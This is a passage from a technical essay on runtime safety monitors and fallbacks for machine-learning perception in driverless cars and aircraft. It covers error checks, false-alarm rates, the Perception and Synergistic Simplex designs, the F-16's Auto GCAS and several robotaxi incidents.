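On the network data, the same type of check caught about 80 percent of the random forest's errors, but more than half of its rejections were false alarms. The trade-off was sometimes much worse with images. One image classifier was wrong 41 percent of the time. Combining an unfamiliar-input check with a tuned confidence threshold cut this to 14 percent but rejected more than half of all outputs.

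Still, the check can catch some errors that a confidence threshold misses. In later experiments by the same group, a random forest with a confidence threshold of 0.8 refused 0, 4 and 0 percent of the unfamiliar inputs in three datasets of readings, while an unfamiliar-input check refused 83, 82 and 100 percent.

Someone can also alter an input deliberately to cause an error, and Ferreira and colleagues expect such attacks to fool general-purpose monitors.

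### A second model that predicts errors

Designers can also train a second model to predict when the classifier is wrong. They run the classifier on labelled data, mark each output as right or wrong, and train the second model to tell the two apart. In operation, the governor refuses an output if the second model predicts an error. Some designers have trained such a model on recordings of moments when a human driver had to take over, so that it learns to predict the next takeover.

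*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) presents SPROUT, a monitor that needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It calculates several measures of uncertainty, including the classifier's confidence, its agreement with other classifiers, and how well an autoencoder can rebuild the input. A second model combines these measures into a decision to pass or refuse the output.

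The researchers used 35 datasets and more than 20 classifiers. They trained the second model on some of the datasets and tested it on others. For images, they trained it on three datasets and tested it on a fourth, repeating this until each had been the test set. This is a fairer test than using the same dataset throughout, although some of the uncertainty measures still needed training data from the new task.

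SPROUT's best result was on network data, where logistic regression was wrong 22.6 percent of the time. SPROUT rejected 22.6 percent of the outputs and let no errors through, so almost every output it rejected was wrong. For an image classifier that identified food, it cut the errors that got through from 16.7 to 3.3 percent of outputs. It made only a small difference for pictures of flowers and facial expressions.

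Agreement with other classifiers was the most useful measure for images. It accounted for almost half of the influence on the second model's decisions, compared with about a third for the two measures based only on the classifier's own confidence. However, running the extra classifiers takes time, and SPROUT made classification four to five times slower, depending on the task. If the car's classifier took 20 milliseconds, a fivefold slowdown would add 80 milliseconds, during which the car would travel 1.5 metres at 19 m/s.

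A second model can learn which combinations of signs tend to accompany errors, so it can catch some confident errors that a confidence threshold would miss. It is less likely to catch errors that differ from those in its training data or that the other classifiers also make. An accurate classifier also makes few errors for the second model to learn from. If 0.1 percent of its outputs are wrong, it makes 1,000 errors on a million labelled pictures, and perhaps only a handful of those involve calling a road empty when a pedestrian is on it.

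### Physical constraints

Some labels conflict with measurements of the object's size or movement. If a sensor measures the distance to an object, the governor can estimate the object's height:

height = height in the picture × distance / focal length,

where the height in the picture and the camera's focal length are both in pixels. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the classifier outputs "pedestrian" for a shape 100 pixels high. If the object is 40 metres away, it must be 4 metres tall, so the governor refuses the label. A shape 45 pixels high at the same distance would be 1.8 metres tall, which is plausible.

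An object that crosses the road at walking pace is probably not a "vehicle", even if the classifier labels it as one with high confidence in every image. Checking the label against a physical measurement such as speed can therefore catch an error that the classifier makes confidently and consistently, provided that the label implies something measurable and the measurement does not come from the classifier.

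But many wrong labels are physically plausible. A person pushing a bicycle is about the size of a cyclist and may move as fast as a slow one. Ferreira and colleagues note that simple sensors can check where an object is but not a purely semantic label, which concerns only what the object is. A laser scanner, for example, cannot reliably distinguish a pedestrian from another moving object. A car that stopped for everything the scanner detected would be too cautious to be useful.

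The label "empty road" is particularly difficult to check because the classifier has not marked any object to measure. To reject the label, the governor needs separate evidence that something is there. Ferreira and colleagues describe a system that compares detections from two cameras and treats a disagreement as a possible missed object. A lidar detector that works independently of the classifier could also provide such evidence.

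### How many of the alarms are real

A monitor can catch most errors and still produce mostly false alarms, because a good classifier is nearly always right. Suppose a classifier produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the errors and refuses 2 percent of the correct outputs will refuse 900 wrong outputs and 19,980 correct ones.

- Of the 1,000 wrong outputs, it catches 900 and misses 100.
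- Of the 999,000 correct outputs, it refuses 19,980.
- It therefore raises 20,880 alarms, of which 900, or 4.3 percent, are real.

At ten labels a second, a million outputs cover about 28 hours of driving. The car would have about 720 false alarms an hour, or one every five seconds on average.

The share of real alarms depends heavily on how often the classifier is wrong:

| Outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
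|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% |

This makes benchmark results look better than they would in a car with a good classifier. In Zoppi and colleagues' results, the classifiers were wrong 6 to 41 percent of the time. For XGBoost on the leak data, the unfamiliar-input check refused about 0.08 percent of the correct outputs and caught 99 percent of the errors, so almost all of its alarms were real. If the check's rates stayed the same but only 0.1 percent of outputs were wrong, it would raise about 990 real alarms and 830 false ones per million outputs.

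Some common performance measures also allow too many false alarms. One listed by Ferreira and colleagues is the share of invalid inputs a monitor catches when it is set to accept 95 percent of valid inputs. Rejecting the other 5 percent would mean about 50,000 false alarms per million valid inputs, however good the score.

When 0.1 percent of outputs are wrong, a monitor that catches 90 percent of the errors can refuse no more than about 0.09 percent of the correct outputs, or one in 1,100, if at least half of its alarms are to be real. Designers can reduce the number of interventions by having the governor wait for several refusals in a row, but waiting for five would take half a second, in which a car at 19 m/s travels almost 10 metres. They can also make the first response milder. Braking hard every five seconds would make the car unusable and could cause rear-end collisions, whereas slowing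 slightly would give the governor time to check the next few pictures.

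## Making the safety decision without the classification

Designers can avoid some of the difficulty of checking labels by building a safety function that doesn't use them. A car that brakes for anything solid in its path has to detect the object, but it doesn't have to classify it as a pedestrian, a bicycle or a fallen tree.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the Simplex pattern, in which a simple component overrides a complex one, to obstacle detection. The ordinary software drives the car, using neural networks to detect and classify objects. The governor looks for obstacles with a geometric method that engineers can analyse mathematically, and it brakes if the networks have missed one that the car might hit.

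Missed obstacles are a common factor in fatal crashes. Bansal and colleagues reviewed four such crashes with public investigation reports. In each, the software either failed to detect or ignored something in the car's path: a truck, a semi-trailer, a roadside crash cushion, and the woman in Tempe.

### What a car must know to avoid a collision

Suppose each obstacle i covers an area Oᵢ of the road. To avoid a collision, the car must stay out of O₁, out of O₂, and so on for all M obstacles. That is the same as staying out of one combined area:

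car's position ∉ O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_M.

The governor can check this condition without knowing which part of the combined area belongs to which obstacle, or what any obstacle is. Bansal and colleagues conclude that avoiding a collision does not require classification, although labels help a car plan its route and drive smoothly.

The governor can ignore an obstacle's height unless the car could pass underneath. It can also ignore an object that is completely hidden behind another, because the car would hit the nearer one first. It needs only the distance to each remaining obstacle and a line on the road that the car must not cross. The car brakes too early if the governor underestimates the distance, but it may not stop in time if the governor overestimates it. Only the overestimation error therefore needs a strict upper bound.

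The argument is sound for where obstacles are now. But a car takes time to stop, so the governor also has to predict where the combined area will be a few seconds later. Labels help because a parked lorry and a child at the kerb are likely to move differently. Without them, the governor has to allow for every movement an object could make. Perception Simplex calculates the region an obstacle could reach from its position, speed and maximum acceleration. If the designers set that maximum at 3 m/s² for everything, a stationary object could move more than 8 metres while a car brakes to a halt from 17.7 m/s at 7.5 m/s². A car that braked for every such possibility would hardly move on a busy street.

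### A detector with a provable range

The governor uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. A lidar sensor on the car's roof has a vertical stack of lasers, and each laser measures the distance to the first thing its beam hits. The algorithm takes the points from one vertical column, starting with the lowest, and calculates the angle of the line between each point and the next:

angle = arctan(difference in height / difference in horizontal distance).

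Two neighbouring points on a flat road give an angle of 0°, and two points on the back of a lorry give 90°. The algorithm marks an obstacle wherever the angle changes by more than a threshold, here 10°.

In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), the same team first proved when this works. An upright obstacle on a flat road is certain to be detected if at least two beams hit it. If α is the angle between the last point on the road and the first point on the obstacle, the angle changes by α at the road point and by 90° − α at the obstacle point. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, well above the threshold.

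If only one beam hits the obstacle, α itself has to exceed 10°. Suppose the last point on the road is 2 metres in front of the obstacle. A beam that hits the obstacle 0.5 metres above the ground gives an angle of 14°, which is enough, but one that hits it at 0.3 metres gives only 8.5°, so the algorithm treats the point as part of the road.

The beams spread out with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller to be certain of detection. The team summarises this as a straight line: the algorithm always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

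y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. They extend the analysis to sloping obstacles, sloping roads, objects raised off the ground and small errors in the measured distance.

The guarantee has three further conditions:

- The beams must return. Smoke, fog, rain and very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces can prevent this.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it. For the sensor in one set of real driving data, this means less than 18 cm at 75 metres.
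- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. With that sensor, the nearest such point is 6.7 metres away, so closer obstacles need additional sensors mounted lower down.

The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The full algorithm then groups points and filters out noise, which reduces false alarms, but nobody has proved that these later steps never discard a real obstacle.

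### The speed limit and the tests

Once the designers know the distance at which detection is certain, they can use it as the length of clear road in the stopping rule. Bansal and colleagues did this for a simulated car that could brake at 7.5 m/s² with a delay of 0.01 seconds. They assumed that obstacles were at least 0.75 metres high, the height they used for the back of a saloon car, and calculated a top speed of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. That speed implies certain detection at about 21 metres, although the lidar had a range of 100 metres.

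The delay of 0.01 seconds looks too short, because the governor's software took up to 0.048 seconds in the team's own measurements. A delay of 0.048 seconds would lower the limit to 17.4 m/s, and the example car's half-second delay would lower it to 14.4 m/s.

Bad weather also lowers the limit. By the team's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated car could detect obstacles only up to 10 metres away and would have to stay below about 12 m/s. In dense fog, the range would be 1 metre, but the lidar's beams first hit the road 3.9 metres away, so no speed would be guaranteed safe. The governor therefore needs a reliable way to measure visibility, which the team leaves to other research.

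The researchers tested the detector on real data from 16 clear-weather scenes, picked at random from recordings by Waymo, a driverless-taxi company. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision and were not too close for the sensor. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found them too. In 153 cases the reference label was larger than the object or out of place, and in the other 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two boxes.

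Finding no misses is encouraging, but the people who judged the doubtful cases had also designed the governor. The 7,565 obstacles also include repeats, because the same vehicle appears in many successive frames. All 10 split boxes, for example, came from one vehicle.

The team also ran 2,400 simulations with Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The car started at 5 to 40 m/s, with a stationary vehicle 10 to 100 metres ahead. In a third of the runs, the team used fault injection to leave the vehicle out of the governor's copy of Apollo's object list. In another third, the car braked fully from the start, which gave the best result physically possible. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, these two sets of runs had the same outcomes. At higher speeds, the car crashed more often with the injected fault than with immediate braking, as expected.

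### Objects that the software detects but mislabels

The Perception Simplex governor doesn't brake for every obstacle in the car's path. Its procedure is:

1. List the obstacles that the geometric detector finds.
2. Check whether the driving software's own list contains each one, at about the right distance.
3. If it does, leave the driving software in control.
4. If it doesn't, and the car might hit the obstacle before it could stop, brake.

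So the governor protects against a missed obstacle but not against a wrong decision about a detected one. This is a serious gap if the governor is meant to contain misclassification. Uber's software in Tempe had detected the woman but mislabelled her. If the governor had compared its results with the software's full list of detected objects, it would have found her there and not braked. It might have braked if it had used a list of the objects the planner was responding to.

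Bansal and colleagues chose this behaviour deliberately. In their example, a deer jumps in front of the car. Hitting the deer may be better than colliding with other vehicles by swerving or braking. The governor cannot compare these outcomes, so it gives up control once the driving software has detected the deer.

Designers who want protection against wrong labels could apply the stopping rule to every obstacle the lidar finds, whether or not the driving software has listed it. The governor would then be independent of the classifier, but it would intervene more often. For example, it might brake when the planner was about to steer safely around a parked van.

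### Allowing some learned outputs into the governor

Perception Simplex can be too cautious even when it works as designed. It doesn't use lane markings, so it may make an emergency stop for a vehicle parked in the next lane. A neural network could identify the vehicle's lane, but standards for safety-critical software do not allow a safety function to rely on unverified outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) examines when a governor can use such outputs without losing its guarantee.

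The analysis uses a graph like the one for finding routes around a governor, but gives each arrow a probability that a fault passes along it. The main nodes are the learned obstacle detector, the geometric detector that checks it, a learned lane detector, and the planner. The graph must contain no loops.

**Independent functions.** Two functions count as independent if no chain of arrows leads from either one to the other. Bansal and colleagues treat lane detection and obstacle detection as independent in this sense. Write f₁ for the chance that a lane fault reaches the planner directly, f₂ for the chance that an obstacle-detection fault reaches it when nothing stops it, and f₃ for the chance that a lane fault spreads to the geometric detector. The probability that the planner fails is then:

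| Faulty function | No governor | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detector only | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detector only | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

The first row shows the guarantee that a missed obstacle never makes the planner fail if the lane detector is right, whether or not the governor uses lane information. The last row shows the drawback of using that information. When both functions are faulty, the lane fault can reach the planner directly, or it can disable the geometric detector and let the missed obstacle through. The formula is 1 minus the chance that neither happens, which is (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂f₃). With invented values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 for f₁, f₂ and f₃, the planner would fail 65 percent of the time without a governor, 30 percent with Perception Simplex and 44 percent with Synergistic Simplex.

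**Upstream functions** supply input to the learned obstacle detector. One example is a program that cleans up the camera picture. If the governor also uses the cleaned-up picture, one fault can mislead both the learned detector and the geometric one. If f₄ is the chance that the program's fault spreads to the geometric detector, the planner fails with probability f₂f₄ when the program and the learned detector are both faulty. This probability was zero under Perception Simplex, so Synergistic Simplex prohibits links from upstream functions to the governor.

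Downstream functions use the learned obstacle detector's output. Bansal and colleagues exclude them because a link back to the governor would create a loop that their model cannot represent, and they leave a full analysis to future work. There is also a practical objection to using these functions, since a program that predicts the paths of detected objects will have no path for an object the detector missed.

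Synergistic Simplex also sends information from the governor back to the planner. When the planner proposes an unsafe action, the governor sends back the limits that the action would break and requests a new proposal. The governor accepts the new proposal if it is safe and otherwise uses the fallback. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action is always safe if the governor's check never approves an unsafe one and a safe fallback is always available. The proof assumes that the situation stays fixed while the planner computes a new proposal. A real car keeps moving, so the governor also needs a deadline for the second proposal, and the stopping rule has to account for the time spent waiting.

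### Simulations of Synergistic Simplex

The main tests used the driving simulator CARLA and TransFuser++, a neural network that turns camera and lidar data into driving commands. Bansal and colleagues recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so the car drove as if the network had missed the obstacle. The governor's response depended on the network's lane estimates. It braked for an obstacle in the car's own lane, released the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignored anything further away.

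Each configuration had 10 runs:

| System | Obstacle in lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in lane: routes completed | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No system hit the obstacle in the next lane. A run ended whenever emergency braking stopped the car, so neither governor completed a route with an obstacle in the car's own lane.

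Lane information helped the car keep moving. If the two governors were equally likely to complete a route, a gap as large as 1 completed route against 7 would occur only about 2 percent of the time. The absence of collisions is much weaker evidence of safety. A system that crashed in a quarter of such situations would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of getting through ten independent runs without a collision. The case for safety therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions, and the simulations mostly show that the software behaves as designed.

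TransFuser++ cannot accept limits from a governor, so the team tested the request for a new plan in a different simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner had started to change lanes before the car reached the zone where the governor would brake. No test combined both directions of communication in one car.

### Moving obstacles, failed sensors and wrong lanes

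The guarantee covers obstacles that are standing still or moving away. Bansal and colleagues argue that this makes it suitable for motorways, where a barrier keeps oncoming traffic away. The argument holds for the vehicle directly ahead, because even if it brakes hard, it stops further away than it is now. But the proof does not cover a car that cuts in from the next lane, because that car enters the clear stretch from the side.

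Lane information can make this weakness worse. The woman in Tempe approached through the neighbouring lanes, and the Synergistic Simplex governor would only have released the throttle for an object there. Perception Simplex might have braked earlier, but only if the driving software had missed her, and its guarantee did not cover a person crossing the road either.

A more recent crash involved a pedestrian whom no sensor could have detected early. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, according to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a place with children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles.

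A governor could reduce this risk without identifying the child by assuming that someone might step out from behind any parked vehicle. To stop in time if a person appeared 5 metres ahead, the example car, with its half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², could travel at no more than 5.3 m/s, or 19 km/h. Driving past every parked car at that speed would be impractical, but the governor could use a map and a clock to apply the rule only near schools at certain times.

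The proof also assumes that all sensors work. In the CARLA tests, the neural network and the geometric detector both used lidar, which puts lidar upstream of both in the fault graph. Synergistic Simplex forbids this type of shared dependence between software functions. A lidar fault in a car could affect both, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

Bansal and colleagues compare their third assumption, correct lane detection, to the assumption that the brakes work. They argue that a car with a faulty lane detector is in danger anyway because it may drift into oncoming traffic. But some lane errors would be harmless without the new link. If the network places a lane boundary a metre too far to one side for half a second, the car might hardly move off course, yet the governor could assign a stopped lorry to the next lane and fail to brake for it. By the team's formulas, the extra risk when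 both functions are faulty is f₂f₃(1 − f₁), which they consider acceptable because Perception Simplex gave no guarantee in that situation either.

### Two outputs of one network

The lane estimates and the detected vehicles in the CARLA tests came from the same neural network, TransFuser++. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) describes the network. The encoder turns camera and lidar data into a compact internal description, which the network uses to produce several outputs, including boxes around vehicles and a top-down map of roads and lane lines. Jaeger and colleagues first trained the encoder on these tasks, then trained the whole network to drive.

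Neither of these outputs depends on the other, so they meet the definition of independence in Synergistic Simplex, but both depend on the encoder. If the graph shows the encoder as a separate node, arrows lead from it to the lane output and on to the governor. A fault in the encoder could make the network miss a lorry and the governor place that lorry in the wrong lane. Synergistic Simplex prohibits a direct link from an upstream function to the governor, and this indirect link can cause the same harm.

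The theorem about independent functions remains true even so. It applies only when the lane estimate is right, and in that case a missed obstacle still causes no failure. What changes is how often the condition holds. From the formulas above, the chance that the planner fails when the network has missed an obstacle is

(f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃) × P(lane wrong, given that the obstacle detector is wrong).

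If the two errors were unrelated, the last factor would be the ordinary rate of lane errors, which may be small. If they often share a cause in the encoder, the factor could be much larger. The CARLA tests could not measure it, because the experimenters replayed driving commands and assumed the lane estimates were correct.

Research on other networks suggests that errors in different outputs are related, though not perfectly. *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sobh, Hamed and colleagues, 2021) studied a driving network with one encoder and separate outputs for tasks such as detecting objects and marking lanes. Attacking one task usually harmed others. Slightly blurring the pictures, without any attack, lowered the object detection score by about a third and the score for marking roads, lanes and vehicles by about 4 percent.

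*Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) offers a more optimistic view. To fool several outputs, an attacker has to find one change to the picture that works on all of them, which is harder than fooling a single output, so if one output fails, another may still be reliable. This argument is reasonable for attackers but doesn't cover fog and glare, which affect the whole picture without anyone having to search for the right change.

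Designers who want to use lane information could take it from a separate network with its own camera, or from a stored map and a positioning system. They should also measure how often the lane estimate is wrong in the pictures where the obstacle detector fails, since its overall accuracy doesn't measure this.

### When the class matters

Avoiding collisions is only part of driving safely. The road under a red light is usually empty, so a lidar detector detects no obstacle there. When Jaeger and colleagues tested TransFuser++ in towns that were not in its training data, it ran a red light about once every 25 kilometres and a stop sign about once every 4 kilometres. A governor that checked only for obstacles would have allowed all of these violations, except where another vehicle was in the way.

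For stop signs, the governor can use a map of their locations and require the car to stop at each one. For traffic lights, the map can supply the position of the stop line, but the governor still needs the light's colour. It can require the car to stop unless the classifier has steadily reported "green" and a second detector gives the same result. A missing or uncertain label then causes an unnecessary stop instead of a dangerous crossing. The governor would still let the car cross if both detectors confidently reported a false "green".

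A stopped school bus is a harder case, because US drivers generally have to stop for one even when their own lane is clear. In late 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars because some of them stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo's account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to a software update that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, so misclassification was not the cause. After the update, the software moved some cars on because it assessed them as blocking the bus. Waymo noted that the collision-avoidance systems "remained fully functional" throughout. No collisions occurred, and nothing in these incidents would have triggered a geometric governor.

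Waymo finished updating the cars in November 2025, but the problem continued. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, one of its cars stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. In November 2026, the regulator began reviewing whether the recall had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the update.

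Once the car has stopped for a likely school bus, a governor could hold it there until the bus drives away or a separate detector has found the lights off and the arm folded for several seconds. Neither the planner nor one remote worker could cancel the hold alone. This still relies on a classifier to recognise the bus, but a false "school bus" label can only keep the car stationary. A broken-down bus would block the car indefinitely, so the system also needs a stricter release procedure, such as approval by two people who have both looked at the live pictures.

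Under both the traffic-light rule and the school-bus hold, a reassuring label needs more evidence than an alarming one. The lane information in Synergistic Simplex is reassuring in this sense, because it leads the governor not to brake.

A lidar detector may register a plastic bag blowing across the road as an obstacle, just as it would a small child, and the label "plastic bag" would allow the car to carry on. Suppose the car is travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) with a half-second delay before braking. If the object is 60 metres away, the car can stop with gentle braking of about 1.8 m/s², so treating a bag as a child causes little disruption. At 25 metres, it needs 5.4 m/s², which could surprise the driver behind. If the governor relied on the label and limited braking to 2 m/s², and the object was in fact a child, the car would hit the child at about 11 m/s (40 km/h). To stay within that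 braking limit without relying on the label, the car would have to travel at no more than 9 m/s (33 km/h) wherever something might appear 25 metres ahead.

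## Providing a fallback that works in time

A governor can detect a breach and trigger the right response but still fail if the response comes too late. The fallback also has to suit the situation. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car seriously injured a pedestrian by carrying out a fallback meant for a different kind of collision.

### The time budget

The governor has to detect the breach and choose a response, the actuators have to react, and the fallback has to make the machine safe, all before the harm occurs. Sherry (2025) calls the time between the triggering event and the harm the "available operational time window".

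For a car, this sum needs some care because braking postpones the collision. At 24 m/s, the example car would reach a stationary lorry 60 metres away in 2.5 seconds. Braking to a halt at 6 m/s² takes 4 seconds, which looks too long. But the car covers only 48 metres while braking, the distance it would cover in 2 seconds at full speed. Braking therefore uses up 2 seconds of the budget and leaves 0.5 for everything else. Dividing the stopping rule by the speed gives the general form:

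t + v/(2a) ≤ d/v.

Here t is the time for detection, decision and actuation, v is the speed, a is the deceleration and d is the length of clear road. The table applies this to three fallbacks at 24 m/s, with half a second for the governor and the brakes. It allows a person another 2 seconds to take over, which is optimistic for someone who isn't watching the road.

| Fallback | Clear road needed | Time to the obstacle at 24 m/s |
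|---|---|---|
| Brake gently, at 2 m/s² | 156 m | 6.5 s |
| Hand over to a person, who brakes at 6 m/s² | 108 m | 4.5 s |
| Brake hard at once, at 6 m/s² | 60 m | 2.5 s |

A governor that waits until the lorry is 100 metres away has already lost the first two options.

Designers have to allow enough time for the slowest case. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a Simplex governor whose calculation took 0.0281 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds at worst, almost 150 times as long. Both times are well within the system's 50-millisecond control period, but an allowance based on the average would be too short on a busier computer. The governor also needs a deadline for the learned component's output, so that the fallback starts if none arrives in time.

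Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, turn the budget into two properties for a computer to prove. The governor must check the system often enough, and the fallback must return the system to a lower level of risk within a fixed time.

### An aircraft that cannot stop

An aircraft diving towards the ground has to pull up, and it keeps losing height while it does so. Suppose it flies at a constant speed v, at an angle γ below the horizontal, and pulls up with a lift of n times its weight. With g for the acceleration of gravity, the height it loses before it is level is

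h = (v²/g) × ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1)).

Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes a real dive by a student in an F-16. The instructor called for a recovery at 12,320 feet and again two seconds later, with the aircraft in a 55-degree dive. As the instructor called a third time, an automatic system began to pull the aircraft up at 8,760 feet and 652 knots (335 m/s).

At that speed and angle, the formula gives a height loss of about 1,160 metres for a pull of 5 g. The aircraft was descending at about 275 m/s, so the pull-up had to start at least 4.2 seconds before the aircraft would otherwise have hit the ground. If the ground had been 2,000 metres below, the aircraft would have hit it in 7.3 seconds at that rate, leaving 3.1 seconds to detect the danger, decide and roll the wings level. With a pull of 2 g, it would have needed about 4,070 metres and could not have recovered.

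### The F-16's record

The system that saved the student, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), is a useful precedent for governors because it overrides a controller that nobody can verify, in this case a human pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level at the last instant and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot doesn't have to act, but can override the system.

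The US Air Force began using the system in late 2014. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, reported the fourth confirmed save. Lockheed Martin, in a page written before mid-2019, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes.

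These counts come from the developers and leave out crashes the system failed to prevent and unnecessary pull-ups. Still, each save is a case where a warning alone might well have failed. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in May 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

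Auto GCAS can also fail along with the rest of the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on an F-16 that crashed in South Korea after losing part of its electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. In less than 30 seconds, the failures had spread to Auto GCAS and to the navigation system that displays heading and horizon.

### Acting early or late

A governor that acts early has more options than one that acts late, and it can use a gentle fallback. But it also raises more false alarms, because it will often intervene when the learned component, or the pilot, was about to correct the problem anyway.

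The designers of the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) chose to have it intervene late. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains why they ranked preventing unnecessary interventions above recovering the aircraft. This ranking makes sense if pilots switch off a system that annoys them, because it can't protect them when it is off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended partly on whether it avoided false alarms and pulled up much as they would have.

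A system that acts late needs a strong fallback. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, examines how to bring Auto GCAS to light aircraft, whose certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. It lists three principles: "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". For cruising flight, it proposes at most one unnecessary activation per 1,000 flight hours, and at most one per 100,000 hours that creates a danger of collision where there was none.

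The version tested for light aircraft fell far short of the first of these targets. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) ran more than 60,000 simulated flights, and the system protected the aircraft in 98.45 percent of them. They also fed it data from more than 8,000 real flights by small Cessna aircraft around Los Angeles, totaling just over 3,000 hours. The system would have intervened unnecessarily at least once in 34 percent of these real flights, which is nearly one affected flight for every hour flown.

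Most of the false alarms occurred near airports, where pilots fly low on purpose. Switching the system off near runways would prevent many of these alarms but would also remove the protection there. In the simulations, most recoveries left a comfortable gap above the terrain, which suggests that the system could often have waited longer.

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) proposes a way for robots to delay switching to a recovery mode for as long as possible. As in Simplex, the learned controller runs freely while a certified switch remains possible, so designers need an accurate model only of the recovery mode.

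### Kinds of fallback

No single fallback is safe everywhere.

| Fallback | When it is safe | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last accepted output | The gap is short and the situation changes slowly | A pedestrian steps out during the gap |
| Slow down | More time or a closer view would settle the doubt | The obstacle is too close for gentle braking |
| Stop and stay | Standing still is stable and others can avoid the machine | The car is on a railway crossing, or the machine is flying |
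| Pull over | Sensors can confirm that the way is clear | Someone is beside or under the car |
| Hand over to a person | The person is alert, informed and has time | The person is distracted or has no idea what went wrong |
| Use a simpler controller | It can recover from the present state | The state is outside its proven region, or it needs a failed sensor |

*Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes stopping safely from merely suppressing the current action. Stopping a car takes working brakes and a clear stretch of road. A drone that lands when its camera fails needs a landing place clear of roads and trees. The governor may therefore have to restrict the drone's route while everything is working, so that such a place is always within reach.

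Fallbacks can also cause harm. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) specifies that an aircraft's recovery manoeuvre must not injure the pilot, damage the airframe or make the aircraft uncontrollable, and that the pilot must be able to intervene.

Handing control to a person needs no further software, but it tends to happen when the available information is worst. Sherry describes an aircraft whose airspeed sensors froze intermittently and gave conflicting readings. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots received a stream of error messages that didn't tell them what was wrong. They had to identify the problem from the beginning, with part of the time window already gone.

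If the example car relied on a person who took 2 seconds to respond, its top speed with 60 metres of clear view would fall from 24 to 15.7 m/s (57 km/h). It is better for the governor to start braking at once and let the person take over during the braking. Uber's software in Tempe instead held back the brakes for a second without alerting the operator.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise was waiting at a red light in San Francisco with nobody on board. A Nissan with a human driver was stopped in the next lane. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed what happened next, using an investigation that Cruise had commissioned.

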